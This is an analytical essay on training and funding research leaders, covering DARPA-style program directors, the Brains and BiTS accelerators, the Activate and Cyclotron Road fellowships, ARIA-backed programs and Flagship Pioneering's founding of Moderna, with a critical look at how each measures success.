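More often, directors give projects extra time. The average finished project in Goldstein and Kearney's 2024 study was supposed to last 2.2 years but took 2.7, and its budget grew from $2.1 million to $2.4 million. *Know when to fold ‘em* (2020), by the same researchers, found that ARPA-E staff changed projects frequently and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce early results than other projects of similar final size. The staff may have correctly identified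 the weak projects, or the cuts themselves may have made early results less likely.

Reinhardt estimates that only 5 to 10 of every 100 DARPA programs produce transformative research. If he is right about this and about how few projects end early, most of DARPA's work runs to completion without producing anything transformative. Like a venture investor, the agency depends on a few great successes, and the internet and GPS would justify many disappointing programs. But because successes are so rare, it would take a very long time to tell a good program director from a lucky one by counting them.

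### Brokers between researchers

Program managers may contribute more by bringing researchers together than by choosing proposals. In *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, Fuchs studied DARPA's Microsystems Technology Office from 1992 to 2008, drawing partly on interviews with program managers. She found that managers acted as brokers, gathering scientists to think up new directions and introducing researchers who had no other reason to talk to one another.

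The period included Tony Tether's time as director, which began in 2001. The share of DARPA's money going to academics fell by half, projects had to meet strict milestones to continue, and some observers thought the old DARPA was gone. Fuchs argues that these observers looked at the agency's structure and culture and missed the informal practices its managers had kept up.

Her study helps show how managers work, but it can't show whether the technology would have developed without them. Some quantitative evidence supports the idea that managers connect people. Azoulay and colleagues cite a study by Colatat, which found that MIT researchers funded by DARPA were more likely to form new collaborations than those funded by other agencies.

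### Where the model fits

Azoulay and colleagues argue that a coordinated program needs a goal toward which progress can be measured. They doubt that the BRAIN Initiative at the US National Institutes of Health would qualify, because nobody can measure its progress in "revolutionizing our understanding of the human brain". An alignment program would face the same difficulty, because its director would have to turn the aim of AI systems that do what people intend into a target as definite as a price per kilowatt-hour.

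They also think the model works best for technologies that exist but have received little attention, in industries where new ideas struggle to reach users. In energy, for example, a new technology can need a great deal of capital and must compete with established suppliers from the start. The model is less necessary in drug development, because large companies regularly buy promising drugs from startups.

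John Paschkewitz and Dan Patt, both former DARPA program managers, doubt that the US needs more agencies like DARPA. They argue that the country's real advantage is its ability to adopt and spread inventions, according to Good Science Project's *It's a DARPA-filled Week*.

Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that the parts of a program director's job depend on one another. The freedom to fund a risky project, for instance, is less useful to a director who can't change or stop it later. This is a problem for anyone who wants to train program directors outside an agency. A course can teach people to design a program, but they can't choose performers or manage projects until somebody gives them a budget.

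### Brains: 15 weeks to write a plan

In late 2022, Elliott spoke to leaders of FROs and of new agencies modeled on DARPA. He concluded that they had no good way to find and train people to lead programs, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Welcome to the Big If True Science Accelerator (BiTS)*. He designed Brains (Breakthrough Research Accelerator for Innovative Non-profit Science) and developed it with Speculative Technologies, Reinhardt's nonprofit research laboratory for materials and manufacturing. They tried it with ARIA's first program directors and with an open class that ran from January to April 2024.

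Speculative Technologies receives about 100 applications a year, and each of the first two classes began with 16 scientists. It looks for people with deep technical knowledge and an idea that is too big or engineering-heavy for one academic laboratory but needs too much research for a startup. Fellows attend part-time for 15 weeks and learn to design a research program, manage teams of scientists and, above all, pitch to possible funders and employers. Staff rate them throughout, and each fellow finishes with a two-page plan and a presentation.

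In an earlier proposal for a similar group of "field strategists", Speculative Technologies said that a design should identify an idea that people are neglecting or pursuing badly, and explain why. The design should also describe the work that would unlock the idea in the short term and name the people who should do that work, fund it and use the results.

Speculative Technologies' *Meet the 2025 Brains Fellows* shows the kinds of plans fellows bring. Alina Chan, a geneticist who has worked at the Broad Institute, wanted to build an atlas of research that could cause a pandemic, so that governments and funders could track and regulate it. Blake Courter, who has worked on engineering software for three decades, planned open-source tools to connect the separate systems engineers use for design, simulation and manufacturing. Neither plan much resembles BEEST, which has ten teams and a single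 target. Courter's tools might suit an FRO, and Chan's atlas will depend heavily on whether governments want to use it.

Fifteen part-time weeks is also much less time than program designers usually get. Speculative Technologies gives its own program leads nine months of full-time work to produce a detailed roadmap and a network of people who want to carry it out (*Program Lead Job Description*). ARPA-E directors can take 18 months. A Brains plan is therefore closer to a first pitch than to a program ready to launch.

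Five fellows dropped out of the first class and one out of the second. Speculative Technologies considers Brains a success so far, but says its "true metric" is how many fellows are leading coordinated research programs two years after they finish. The first class reached the two-year mark in spring 2026, and the second will in spring 2027. There is no readily available count for the first class, or of how many fellows in either class found funding for their plans. Reinhardt (2025) announced that applications for a third class opened in October 2025.

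After the second class, Speculative Technologies looked for a University of Pennsylvania student to interview at least half of the fellows and estimate what the program had done for them. It offered the student the CVs and proposals of both fellows and rejected applicants. The rejected applicants could serve as a comparison group, which Entrepreneurs First and Convergent lack, although 32 fellows are too few for a precise estimate.

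### Big if True Science: a funder in the room

Elliott is now chief scientist at Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that helps donors design and run science programs. Its Big if True Science accelerator (BiTS) grew out of Brains and has a similar format. It trains people to direct programs at agencies, but also to lead philanthropic programs or found FROs. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, recommended $250,000 for it in April 2025, after an earlier grant, according to Good Ventures' *Renaissance Philanthropy — Big if True Science Accelerator (2025)* (2025).

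BiTS has grown quickly by finding government partners. Renaissance Philanthropy's *BiTS Fellows* lists 12 people from a cohort with ARIA and 10 from a cohort with Germany's innovation agency SPRIND, both in 2025, and 13 from a 2026 cohort for the Americas. Another 10 joined a cohort with Japan's Cabinet Office, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Introducing the next round of Big if True Science Accelerator Fellows*.

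Some fellows had done similar work before. Jo Melville had managed more than $100 million in grants at ARPA-E, and Graham Lederer had led a DARPA-funded program on critical minerals. Others were still doctoral students. None of the 35 listed fellows proposed a program on alignment. The closest was Chris Ganje's biosecurity plan, which included safeguards for AI tools that design biological molecules and so would count as AI resilience.

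SPRIND funds ambitious technology through multi-stage competitions called Challenges. In the fall of 2025, ten fellows spent 15 weeks turning their ideas into designs for Challenges or other programs with eight-figure budgets, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Introducing the Inaugural EU Cohort of the Big if True Science Accelerator*. Their mentors included Cheryl Martin, formerly of ARPA-E, and Renee Wegrzyn, the first director of the US health agency ARPA-H. In December they presented their designs to funders in Berlin.

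Joe Meyerowitz's plan became more specific as it developed. Microbes can make many of the chemicals that now come from oil, but manufacturers then have to separate the product from everything else in the tank. Meyerowitz initially aimed to create better tools for this step, so that products made by microbes could compete with petrochemicals on cost. In the later version, engineered communities of microbes would carry out the separation. The plan also included a platform to take this method from the laboratory bench to a pilot plant, and aimed to cut costs roughly tenfold.

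The final plan has a cost target like BEEST's. But BEEST let teams propose very different batteries, while Meyerowitz chose one family of solutions in advance. Choosing in advance makes a program easier to explain and run, but risks missing a better solution outside that family.

Two members of the cohort now lead eight-figure SPRIND Challenges, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Applications Open for Big if True Science Accelerator x SPRIND Second Cohort*. One Challenge is about using communities of microbes for manufacturing, and the other is about monitoring female hormones continuously. Renaissance Philanthropy doesn't name the leaders, but the subjects match the plans of Meyerowitz and Ida Tin, the former chief executive of the women's health app Clue. Tin's plan seems to have changed much less. It began and ended as a way to monitor four sex hormones continuously.

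| | Brains | BiTS with SPRIND |
|---|---|---|
| First class | January to April 2024 | Fall 2025 |
| Fellows at the start | 16 | 10 |
| What fellows produce | A two-page plan and a pitch | A design for a Challenge or similar program |
| Who might pay for it | Any funder or employer the fellow can interest | SPRIND, or another funder at the demo day |
| Fellows known to lead a program | No count available | 2 |

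The two courses teach much the same things, so the most important difference is probably the funder. A Brains fellow has to find someone who cares about the problem and has millions to spend on it. SPRIND helped set up its BiTS cohort because it wanted people to design and lead Challenges, and its staff could tell fellows what it could fund. For the second cohort, which Renaissance Philanthropy scheduled for July to November 2026, SPRIND's Challenge team joined the mentors. The drawback is that fellows may shape their ideas to suit one agency.

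### Does a plan count as a result?

An ARPA-E director's plan goes to an agency with money set aside for such programs. Most accelerator fellows have no such agency behind them, and neither accelerator controls enough money to launch every good plan. Two of the ten SPRIND fellows obtained funding for a program. Renaissance Philanthropy doesn't report how many fellows in its other cohorts did. In a press release in Q92.3's *$268 million raised for its programs and funds*, it says that fellows have taken jobs at organizations such as SPRIND and Google DeepMind, but not how many.

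Even the two SPRIND Challenges are hard to interpret. SPRIND has launched about 20 Challenges, and would presumably have spent the money on others if BiTS hadn't existed. BiTS may have helped it find two better topics, or two better leaders, than it would have found alone. That could be very valuable, but it isn't the same as raising two additional eight-figure sums for science. Tin had also run a company whose app has more than ten million users, and might have persuaded a funder without the training.

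A plan can be useful even if nobody funds it. Another researcher may use it, or the author may discover after a few weeks that the idea doesn't work, which wastes much less effort than discovering it after five years. A scientist who has learned to design programs can also try again with a different idea. But an accelerator that counted every finished plan as a success would have little reason to turn away weak ideas, because almost anyone who stays for 15 weeks can write two pages.

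Funding is a better measure, though it depends on the author's reputation and the interests of that year's funders as well as the quality of the plan. Speculative Technologies' two-year measure is better still, because it is based on whether someone is leading a program. But it would also count a fellow whom an agency was going to hire anyway.

The accelerators could get some evidence sooner about whether their training works. Speculative Technologies keeps fellows' intermediate drafts, so experienced program directors could read early and final versions without knowing which was which and choose the ones they would fund. If they didn't prefer the final versions, the training would be hard to defend. Even if they did, fellows might only have become better at pitching, which is a large part of what Brains teaches.

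Giving a few fellows a small budget would test more of the job. A fellow could choose three teams, pay them for several months of preliminary work, then compare their results and tell at least one that it won't continue. Watching this would give a funder better reason to trust the fellow with a full program than a two-page plan can.

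## Activate and Cyclotron Road: fellowships that turn scientists into founders

Fellows at Brains and BiTS spend 15 weeks on a plan, then look for funding to carry it out. Cyclotron Road and the nonprofit Activate pay scientists for two years while they try to turn laboratory work into a product. Their fellows already have a technology, unlike most people who join Entrepreneurs First. But few of them have run an organization, and the fellows usually can't yet show that the technology will work outside a laboratory or that anyone will buy it.

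### From Berkeley to four national laboratories

Cyclotron Road started in 2015 at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government research center in California. The name combines the lab's address with a reference to Sand Hill Road, the Silicon Valley street known for its venture capital firms, according to Cyclotron Road's *The World's First Entrepreneurial Research Fellowship*. Ilan Gur, who helped create the program and later became the first chief executive of ARIA, told Berkeley Lab that science startups were hard to launch because they needed facilities, equipment and a lot of expertise.

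New energy technologies take years and a great deal of capital to develop, and the US Department of Energy's office for energy efficiency and renewable energy (EERE) feared losing a generation of people who might have brought them to market. It created the Lab-Embedded Entrepreneurship Program (LEEP) to give these people an institutional home, with Cyclotron Road as its first site. *Lab-Embedded Entrepreneurship Programs*, an early description, lists two more sites, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. A fourth laboratory has since joined. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced 29 new fellows from 27 startups across the four.

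Activate grew out of Cyclotron Road to offer the same kind of fellowship more widely. The two still run the Berkeley fellowship together, so Berkeley's companies count toward both organizations' results. Activate also has groups in Boston, New York and Houston, and one called Activate Anywhere for people elsewhere in the country. It supported nine fellows in its first year and had reached 294 by the end of 2025, according to its annual report, *A Proven Model, Built to Scale*.

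Government contracts provided 56% of Activate's $30.7 million revenue in 2025, and foundations and individuals gave 42%. Sponsors influence who gets in. For example, New York State's energy agency runs a program on carbon technology, so the New York group mainly looks for projects that capture, store or use carbon.

### What the fellowship provides

Cyclotron Road offers each fellow a living stipend of $115,000 a year plus health insurance, and gives each project $100,000 to $150,000 of research support at Berkeley Lab (*Empowering Tomorrow's Technology Leaders*). One fellow with one project therefore costs $330,000 to $380,000 over two years, excluding benefits, staff and training. Activate's *Our Flagship Program* describes a package of more than $300,000, including $100,000 for research. Activate takes no shares in the fellows' companies and no rights to their inventions.

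Activate funds only one person per project. A cofounder can join the training as an "affiliate fellow" but gets no stipend. Fellows work full time. Those from a university laboratory have to stop working under their old supervisor, though they can still collaborate with the laboratory. Activate believes that scientists need to direct their own work to become entrepreneurs. A researcher who leaves an established group to start a new one has to make much the same shift to directing their own work.

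The program opens with a week-long retreat, followed by weekly classes. Fellows also meet regularly with a managing director, who has usually worked on a science startup. Activate says fellows consistently rate their relationships with one another as the most valuable part of the program. Some of these relationships prove useful much later. For example, Richard Wang and Steven Kaye, who joined three years apart, now lead Voya Energy, which launched in 2025 with $13 million.

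Alexis Harroun joined in 2023 after finishing a PhD, with no cofounder and an early idea based on research into engines for rocket launches. Harroun's managing director suggested a National Science Foundation course in which founders interview possible customers. Within six months Harroun had settled on a different market, thrusters for spacecraft already in orbit. The company, Juno Propulsion, now has a team of five and has raised $1.2 million. It also won a NASA prize that will pay for a test in space.

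Harroun's change of direction shows why it can make sense to pay the person while the technology is unproven. A grant for a launch engine might have tied Harroun to the wrong market, and an investor would have had to price a company whose product was about to change. Activate's chief executive, Cyrus Wadia, describes projects at this stage as "too soon to price and too easy to walk away" from.

The fellowship can also support nonprofits such as Tatta Bio, which Andre Cornman and Yunha Hwang founded to help biologists study genomes with AI. In its first year in the fellowship, Tatta Bio released SeqHub, a search and annotation tool that researchers at 530 institutions now use. When Hwang got the chance to start a laboratory at MIT, Cornman took over as chief executive and Hwang became chief scientist. Tatta Bio is unusual among Activate's ventures, but a funder can judge it by how widely researchers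 use its tool rather than by how much investment it raises.

### Choosing people who need the help

Activate receives over 800 applications a year and accepts fewer than 6%. For its 2026 cohort, it chose 50 fellows from more than 850 applicants (Activate, 2026). Senior staff assess applicants' technical expertise, and outside specialists and past fellows give further opinions. More than ten specialists review each application that reaches the final week, and a committee for each group then chooses the fellows.

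Activate selects applicants mainly for their own drive and ability to build a technology and lead a team. The project has to be technically sound, reasonably different from what exists and aimed at an important problem, but applicants needn't have settled on a product. Most have tested their idea experimentally, though Activate will also consider an untested concept if the applicant has modeled its costs convincingly.

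Activate backs scientists who haven't yet started a company, but even a gifted scientist must already have an idea of what to build. Cyclotron Road also requires at least four years of research, engineering or technology development after a bachelor's degree.

Other rules exclude people who may not need the program. Cyclotron Road's *What We Look For* rules out anyone who has led the commercial development of a hardware technology and any project that has raised more than $2 million from nongovernmental sources. Activate may also reject a project because it is already on a successful path, or because the applicant hasn't shown how the fellowship would change the project's course.

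Activate tries to choose people for whom the fellowship will make a large difference, as well as people who are likely to succeed. None of the other programs described so far includes this aim so explicitly in its admissions criteria. It is a sensible aim for a nonprofit, but the committee has to guess what would happen to each applicant without the money, and applicants have an obvious reason to say they need it.

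A wrong choice is also more expensive for Activate than for Entrepreneurs First, which spends £6,000 on a London participant's living costs before it decides whether to invest. Activate commits more than $300,000 to a fellow and makes its main choice at admission. In return, fellows have time for experiments that would not fit into 12 weeks. Activate tells them that finding a fatal flaw in their idea is an acceptable outcome, which gives them less reason to hide one.

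### The typical venture behind the $5.5 billion

Activate's *Over Five Billion Reasons to Believe* (March 2026) announced that fellows had raised $5.5 billion in follow-on funding, an average of about $23 million for each of 235 ventures. The annual report's yearly totals show how quickly that average has grown.

| End of year | Fellows | Companies | Follow-on funding | Mean per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
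| 2021 | 103 | 74 | $0.57 billion | $8 million |
| 2022 | 142 | 106 | $1.1 billion | $10 million |
| 2023 | 188 | 141 | $1.9 billion | $13 million |
| 2024 | 249 | 197 | $3.6 billion | $18 million |
| 2025 | 294 | 235 | $5 billion | $21 million |

Activate has since raised the total to $6.5 billion, and with 281 companies the mean is still about $23 million.

A few companies raised much of this money. Around the end of 2024, when Cyclotron Road's companies passed $3 billion, Berkeley Lab listed recent investments and public awards worth about $1.59 billion. Five companies received $1.53 billion of it. Twelve, which makes jet fuel from carbon dioxide, got $645 million, and the geothermal company Fervo Energy got $321 million. The other three, HOPO Therapeutics, Brimstone and Antora Energy, each got between $150 million and $228 million.

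A list of highlights leaves out small awards. But the $1.53 billion was 43% of the $3.6 billion that Activate reported for all 197 of its companies in 2024, so the other 192 had raised an average of at most about $11 million each.

Activate doesn't publish the median, which could be much lower than the mean of $23 million. Suppose 20 of the 235 ventures had raised 90% of the $5.5 billion. The other 215 would then have raised an average of about $2.6 million each. Figures from the newer companies suggest that such a split is plausible. Activate (2025) reported that the 28 companies in Activate Anywhere had raised $56 million by the end of 2024, an average of $2 million each. They were at most about two years into the program, so some may yet raise much more.

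Fervo later raised $1.89 billion by listing on the stock market in 2026. The totals don't seem to include this. Cyclotron Road's companies had raised $4.3 billion before the listing, and Berkeley Lab put their total at just over $4.9 billion afterward, an increase smaller than the amount Fervo raised. Including it would raise the mean for all of Activate's companies by about $7 million but not change the median.

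Sales are a harder test than investment. Activate's companies reported earned revenue of $160 million in 2025, up from $70 million in 2024, though it is unclear from the annual report whether these are yearly figures or running totals. Either way, the companies have received far less from customers than from investors and governments. This is partly because factories for fuel or cement take years to build, so it is too early to call the companies failures.

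Activate said that 96% of its companies were still operating at the end of 2024. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) reports that 92% of the 202 businesses from all the lab-embedded programs have survived, which implies about 16 closures. But nearly half of Activate's companies in 2024 had joined within the previous two years, and many of their founders were still receiving stipends. A small company can also survive on grants for a long time without getting closer to a product.

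### Would the companies exist anyway?

Activate (2023) claimed that its fellows' companies "simply wouldn't exist" without its help. Etosha Cave, who cofounded Twelve, says this is true of that company. That is plausible, because Cave needed early support to build a prototype and test whether the idea would work, and few investors would have been patient enough to provide it. It is much less plausible that the claim holds for all the fellows' companies, since applicants in the top 6% have other ways to raise money.

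Activate also compares follow-on funding with what it spends on fellows. The ratio was 44 to one in 2024, which Activate called a return on investment, and 50 to one in 2025. But donors don't receive any of this money. Investors and public agencies put it into the companies, and the investors expect a profit. In this ratio, Activate also credits the fellowship with every dollar that Fervo raised in the years after its founders left the program.

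There appears to be no independent evaluation of Activate or the lab-embedded programs. Innovation Growth Lab's *The effects of education on entrepreneurship activity* describes the closest evidence, a randomized experiment with 553 science and technology startups in 12 US coworking spaces. The startups that received short, intensive training like an accelerator's were more likely to close than the others, and closed sooner, but those that survived were more likely to raise money and raised more.

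The training may have helped founders recognize and drop bad ideas. That would be a benefit, but it would also make the surviving companies look better even if the training had improved none of them, because fewer weak ones would remain. If Activate's training works the same way, a 96% survival rate is not clearly a good sign. But the trial tested only a short course, without the two years of salary and the laboratory that Activate provides.

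Lyons evaluated another technology entrepreneurship program by comparing people it accepted with finalists it turned down. Participants were more likely to become entrepreneurs later, but the difference was smaller for people who had already founded a technology company. This somewhat supports Cyclotron Road's preference for first-time founders. Rejected finalists are a much better comparison group than all applicants, but the program presumably chose participants for reasons that could also affect whether they became entrepreneurs.

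Activate could run the same kind of study, since it already knows who reached its final week. But over a quarter of applications in 2025 came from people who had applied before, and a rejected finalist may get in a year later. Researchers would therefore need to group people by the first decision they received and follow them for at least five years.

### Two programs in Britain

ARIA funds two programs that also try to move researchers out of their usual careers. The funding comes through the same partnership scheme that brought Convergent Research to Britain. 5050 UK reaches scientists before they have decided to start a company. Encode recruits people for their skill in AI and lets them look for a scientific problem to apply it to.

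| | Activate | 5050 UK | Encode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Scientists with a technology to develop | Scientists and engineers who may want to found a company | AI researchers |
| Length | Two years, full time | A few months, part time | One year |
| Main support | Pay, research money and training | Training and mentors | Funding, computing power and scientific collaborators |
| Reported results | Over 235 ventures and $5.5 billion raised by March 2026 | 26 companies and over £7.5 million raised | Over 50 papers, 25 open tools and two ventures from the first cohort |

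Fifty Years, a venture capital firm, runs 5050 UK, a free course. The firm takes no shares in return, although meeting founders this early presumably helps it find investments. Imperial College London's *5050 Company Creation Programme for Researchers* invites people who aren't sure whether now is the right time to start a company. Seth Bannon, a founding partner at Fifty Years, told ARIA that researchers often lack "confidence and permission" rather than ability.

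In its first 15 months in Britain, 86 scientists and engineers took part, some of them in an AI safety track, and founded 26 companies. Shah reports that these companies raised over £7.5 million, an average of roughly £290,000 each. ARIA's *Backing great scientists to build world-changing companies with Fifty Years* puts the total at more than £7.75 million and describes one researcher who joined with doubts about founding a company and has since raised £1.5 million, about a fifth of that total.

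Comparing £290,000 with Activate's $23 million would be unfair, because some of Activate's companies have had ten years to raise money and 5050 UK provides much less support. If Bannon is right about confidence, a few months of advice may be enough for some researchers, and it is far cheaper than a fellowship. That advice won't be enough for someone who needs two years of experiments before an investor will listen. Participants can also keep their jobs, so the program is a weaker test of whether they would leave those jobs.

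Pillar VC, another venture firm, runs Encode, which places AI researchers with British scientists for a year. The first cohort had 18 fellows from over 600 applications, and the British government added £5 million to double the number of places. For the second cohort, Pillar VC's *Encode Fellowship Cohort 2* (2026) reports 1,429 applications from 116 countries for ten places, an acceptance rate of 0.7%. Four doctoral students are joining the ten fellows.

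One of the new fellows, Harsh Agrawal, will use machine learning to help Molly Stevens's group at the University of Oxford predict how drug-carrying particles interact with cells and the immune system. The group will contribute its knowledge of biology. They would not easily find each other through ordinary hiring, because laboratories struggle to attract AI specialists, and those specialists rarely have access to experimental data.

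Encode also seems to define success more broadly than Activate, judging by Activate's headline figures. According to ARIA's *The next companies coming out of UK science* (2026), a fellow succeeds if the work continues after the year ends. It could become a company, a publicly funded institution, or an open tool, dataset or benchmark that a field adopts. A fellow can therefore choose the form that suits the work, without having to invent a business for something that ought to be free.

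By July 2026, the first cohort had produced over 50 papers, 25 open-source tools and two companies. That is nearly three papers and more than one tool per fellow, which is productive for such a short time. But these counts don't show whether the work meets Encode's own standard, since other researchers may not adopt the tools. A count like Tatta Bio's 530 institutions would be more informative, particularly if Encode repeated it a year or two after the fellows left. Good AI researchers also write papers wherever they work, so the most useful evidence would be results that depended on the collaboration.

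### What the host laboratory adds

Fervo pumps water through hot, fractured rock to generate power. It uses small particles called proppant to keep the cracks open, but little was known about how proppant behaved at such high temperatures. Fervo cofounder Jack Norbeck worked with Berkeley Lab scientists on an experiment to test this. Daniel Sun, who founded Sunchem, used new materials from another Berkeley facility to make a filter that removes heavy metals from wastewater, then tested it under conditions close to those in industry. Sun says this made the technology safe enough for investors to consider.

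A young company could perhaps have bought some of this equipment, but hiring people who knew how to use it would have been harder. Will Liberti, whose company Morphosis is developing a wearable neural interface, used Berkeley Lab's supercomputing center but valued its computing power less than its experts, who helped his team work with very large datasets. By the time its companies had raised $1.1 billion, Cyclotron Road's fellows had worked with more than 70 of the laboratory's scientists, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Cyclotron Road Lab-Embedded Entrepreneurship Program (LEEP) Application Deadline*.

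Activate's Berkeley startups have raised far more than those from its other groups, whose fellows get similar training and money but no national laboratory. Berkeley's 84 startups had raised over $3 billion by around the end of 2024, or about $36 million each, while the other 113 had raised at most $600 million, or around $5 million each. Most of that gap may be due to age, however. Berkeley was Activate's only site until 2020, and Twelve, Fervo, Antora and Brimstone all date from before then. Comparing Berkeley and Boston fellows who started in the same year would be a much better test of whether the laboratory helps.

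The expensive equipment in AI research is mostly computing power. If one AI chip costs $3 an hour to rent, Cyclotron Road's maximum research budget of $150,000 would keep eight chips running for a little under nine months. That would pay for many experiments on small models but not for training anything close to the largest ones. A host with its own computers could let a fellow run an occasional large experiment without making every project pay for that capacity all year.

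Liberti's experience suggests that a host should lend engineers as well as chips. According to ARIA's *Activation Partners*, Open Athena, one of its new partners, will place engineers in ARIA-funded teams to help them use large-scale computing. ARIA is also funding shared machines through a £50 million laboratory with the nonprofit CommonAI. PR Newswire's *ARIA joins CommonAI to launch Scaling Inference Lab* describes the laboratory as infrastructure that organizations can use to run and improve AI systems. But the laboratory's main purpose is to make computing cheaper, so it is only a partial equivalent of Berkeley Lab.

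Access to models is harder to provide. Anyone can study a released model, but a researcher who needs to examine the inside of an unreleased one must get permission from the company that built it. The natural host would then be an AI company or a public institute that has an agreement with one. Berkeley Lab doesn't compete with the startups it hosts and has little to lose if their experiments fail, but an AI company could lose a great deal if a fellow found a serious fault in its product. Before leaving another job, the fellow would need a written right to publish and a guarantee that access would continue after an unwelcome result.

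## Flagship Pioneering: starting with the idea and hiring the leader later

Activate's fellows bring a technology and learn to lead a company. Flagship Pioneering, which creates biotechnology companies in Cambridge, Massachusetts, uses its own staff to create every venture it funds and takes no proposals from outside entrepreneurs, according to Harvard Business School's *Institutionalized Entrepreneurship* (2018). An outside chief executive usually joins once the company has some laboratory results and money.

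Noubar Afeyan, a bioengineer who had already founded and run an instruments company, started Flagship in 2000. Its best-known creation is Moderna, the maker of a COVID-19 vaccine. Edgecliffe-Johnson (2025), in *Noubar Afeyan on the Flagship model for ‘entrepreneuring’*, reports that Flagship had launched 118 companies and employed about 600 people, more than half of them scientists, engineers or doctors. Afeyan told him that entrepreneurship should be "a professional act, not an amateur act". Flagship operates as if good ideas and places to test them were harder to find than people to run the resulting companies, whereas Clifford and Bentinck built Entrepreneurs First on the belief that the world is short of founders.

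### From a question to a company

Each project begins with a question such as "What if mRNA could be a drug?" (Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins.) Flagship's scientists propose an answer, then revise it after asking outside experts to find its weaknesses. The firm calls this process an exploration.

A promising exploration becomes a prototype company, or ProtoCo, with a number instead of a name. Flagship doesn't want to get attached to a venture it may have to close, a speaker from the firm said in a Stanford talk published by the university's entrepreneurship program, STVP (2024). Flagship staff then test the science in a laboratory on a tight budget. If the science holds up, the venture gets a name and a large investment, and Flagship calls it a NewCo. The venture recruits a chief executive, a board and a leadership team only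 at this stage. It later leaves the firm as a GrowthCo, which raises money from other investors.

The yearly numbers here come from Flagship Pioneering's *Process*.

| Stage | Started each year | Who does the work | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 80 to 100 | Flagship scientists and outside experts | A weakness in the hypothesis |
| ProtoCo | 8 to 10 | A founding team from Flagship | Failure to validate the science |
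| NewCo | 6 to 8 | The founding team and newly recruited leaders | Flagship's decision to stop or merge it |
| GrowthCo | No figure given | The company's own management | Failed trials, or investors who won't pay for more |

About nine in ten explorations go no further. Flagship is less consistent about how many ProtoCos survive the next stage. Its own figures imply roughly three-quarters, but Afeyan told Edgecliffe-Johnson that it launches about 15 a year and that six or seven, fewer than half, become companies a year or two later. A firm that has hired a team and filed patents may be reluctant to admit that an idea has failed, so the lower survival rate would be better evidence that the laboratory stage is a demanding test.

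Flagship's description gives no budget for explorations or ProtoCos, but the amount committed to a company becomes public when it launches. BioWorld reported a $50 million commitment to Laronde in 2021. Prologue Medicines started with the same amount in 2024, as did Expedition Medicines in 2025, after three years inside Flagship. If six to eight NewCos a year each got $50 million, the firm would be committing $300 million to $400 million a year. It manages $14 billion, according to the World Economic Forum's *Flagship Pioneering*, so it can afford such sums.

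This order of spending follows the logic of Kerr and colleagues' example, in which a cheap test makes an unlikely project worth considering. It also lets a prospective chief executive examine the data before joining, and they may also be able to question the people who produced it. People who join Entrepreneurs First have to judge a stranger and a half-formed idea at the same time.

### Where Moderna's idea came from

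Many detailed accounts of this process come from people close to Flagship. Gary Pisano, who wrote Harvard's case study of the firm and an article with Afeyan in *Harvard Business Review*, is a Flagship "Academic Partner" and spent a sabbatical there (Flagship Pioneering, *Growth, Innovation, and Making the Impossible Possible with Gary Pisano*). *Moderna (A)*, a Harvard case by Iansiti, Lakhani and colleagues (2020), discloses that Moderna approved it before publication and had paid Lakhani as a "key opinion leader". These sources help explain how Flagship thinks it works. Moderna is a good case for checking them because independent journalists have also investigated its origins.

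Flagship Pioneering's *Moderna Timeline* starts in 2010, when Afeyan met Robert Langer of MIT and Derrick Rossi, a stem cell biologist at Harvard. Rossi had used modified mRNA to turn ordinary cells into stem cells. Afeyan imagined using engineered mRNA as a medicine instead, and launched a month-long exploration that led to LS18, Flagship's eighteenth life sciences company, later renamed Moderna.

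A book excerpt published by Literary Hub gives Rossi a larger role. In April 2010, before he met Afeyan, Rossi showed his results to Timothy Springer, a Harvard colleague who had become rich from biotechnology. Rossi explained that mRNA could get the body's own cells to make drugs and might treat genetic diseases such as cystic fibrosis. Springer offered to invest and brought in Langer, and the three of them went to see Afeyan. Afeyan wanted to be a cofounder and to start with protein treatments for rare diseases instead of stem cells.

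Afeyan seems to have made up his mind quickly. Boston Magazine's *Does Moderna Therapeutics Have the NEXT Next Big Thing?* (2013) describes him looking for reasons the idea might fail as he drove home that evening and finding none by the time he arrived. The month-long exploration that followed may have tested the idea properly, but he was already excited about it.

Moderna is therefore weaker evidence that a firm's own staff can produce great ideas on demand than Flagship's account suggests. An outside scientist brought the discovery and at least part of the idea for using it. Flagship still contributed a lot. It chose a better first use, paid for experiments, filed patents and found someone to run the company.

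### Hiring Stéphane Bancel

Stéphane Bancel was running bioMérieux, a French diagnostics company with about $2 billion in annual sales. Afeyan had tried to hire him for a startup a couple of times before, and Bancel had refused. He told Boston Magazine that he was willing to risk his career on something that might not work, but only if success would change the world.

In February 2011 Afeyan asked Bancel to stop by after work and described a company with one staff scientist and one mouse trial. He spent the next few weeks interviewing the people involved and discussing the offer with his wife, who told him "to stop being French" and take the risk. Bancel joined Flagship as a senior partner in March, with a seat on LS18's board, and became chief executive in October.

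Flagship says the animal experiments that first showed proof of concept took place in 2011 and 2012. So Bancel arrived after the idea but before most of the evidence for it, earlier than the four stages would suggest. He was also an unusual choice to lead a company whose science was so uncertain. According to *Ego, ambition, and turmoil* (Garde, 2016), he had spent most of his career in sales and operations.

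Bancel was very good at raising money, but his management was hard on the staff. Literary Hub's excerpt describes Project 800, an early push to make 800 new mRNA molecules without the robots that large drug companies use. One employee said she passed out in her shower, and the first head of chemistry walked out at midday and never returned. Rossi and Bancel also fell out. Rossi left in 2014 to focus on his academic research, according to Quartz.

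The original plan also changed. In 2016, Moderna abandoned a trial of its intended first treatment, for a rare liver disease, because it couldn't find a dose that was both safe and strong enough in animals. Bancel turned to vaccines, previously an afterthought, because people would need only a few doses. When COVID-19 appeared, Moderna designed a vaccine candidate within two days of the virus's genetic sequence going online.

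Flagship had specified a general method before it found Bancel, but not the product that made Moderna famous. A leader who only carried out the first plan would have failed. Flagship's model requires a leader who believes in the idea enough to leave a good job for it but can recognize when part of it is wrong.

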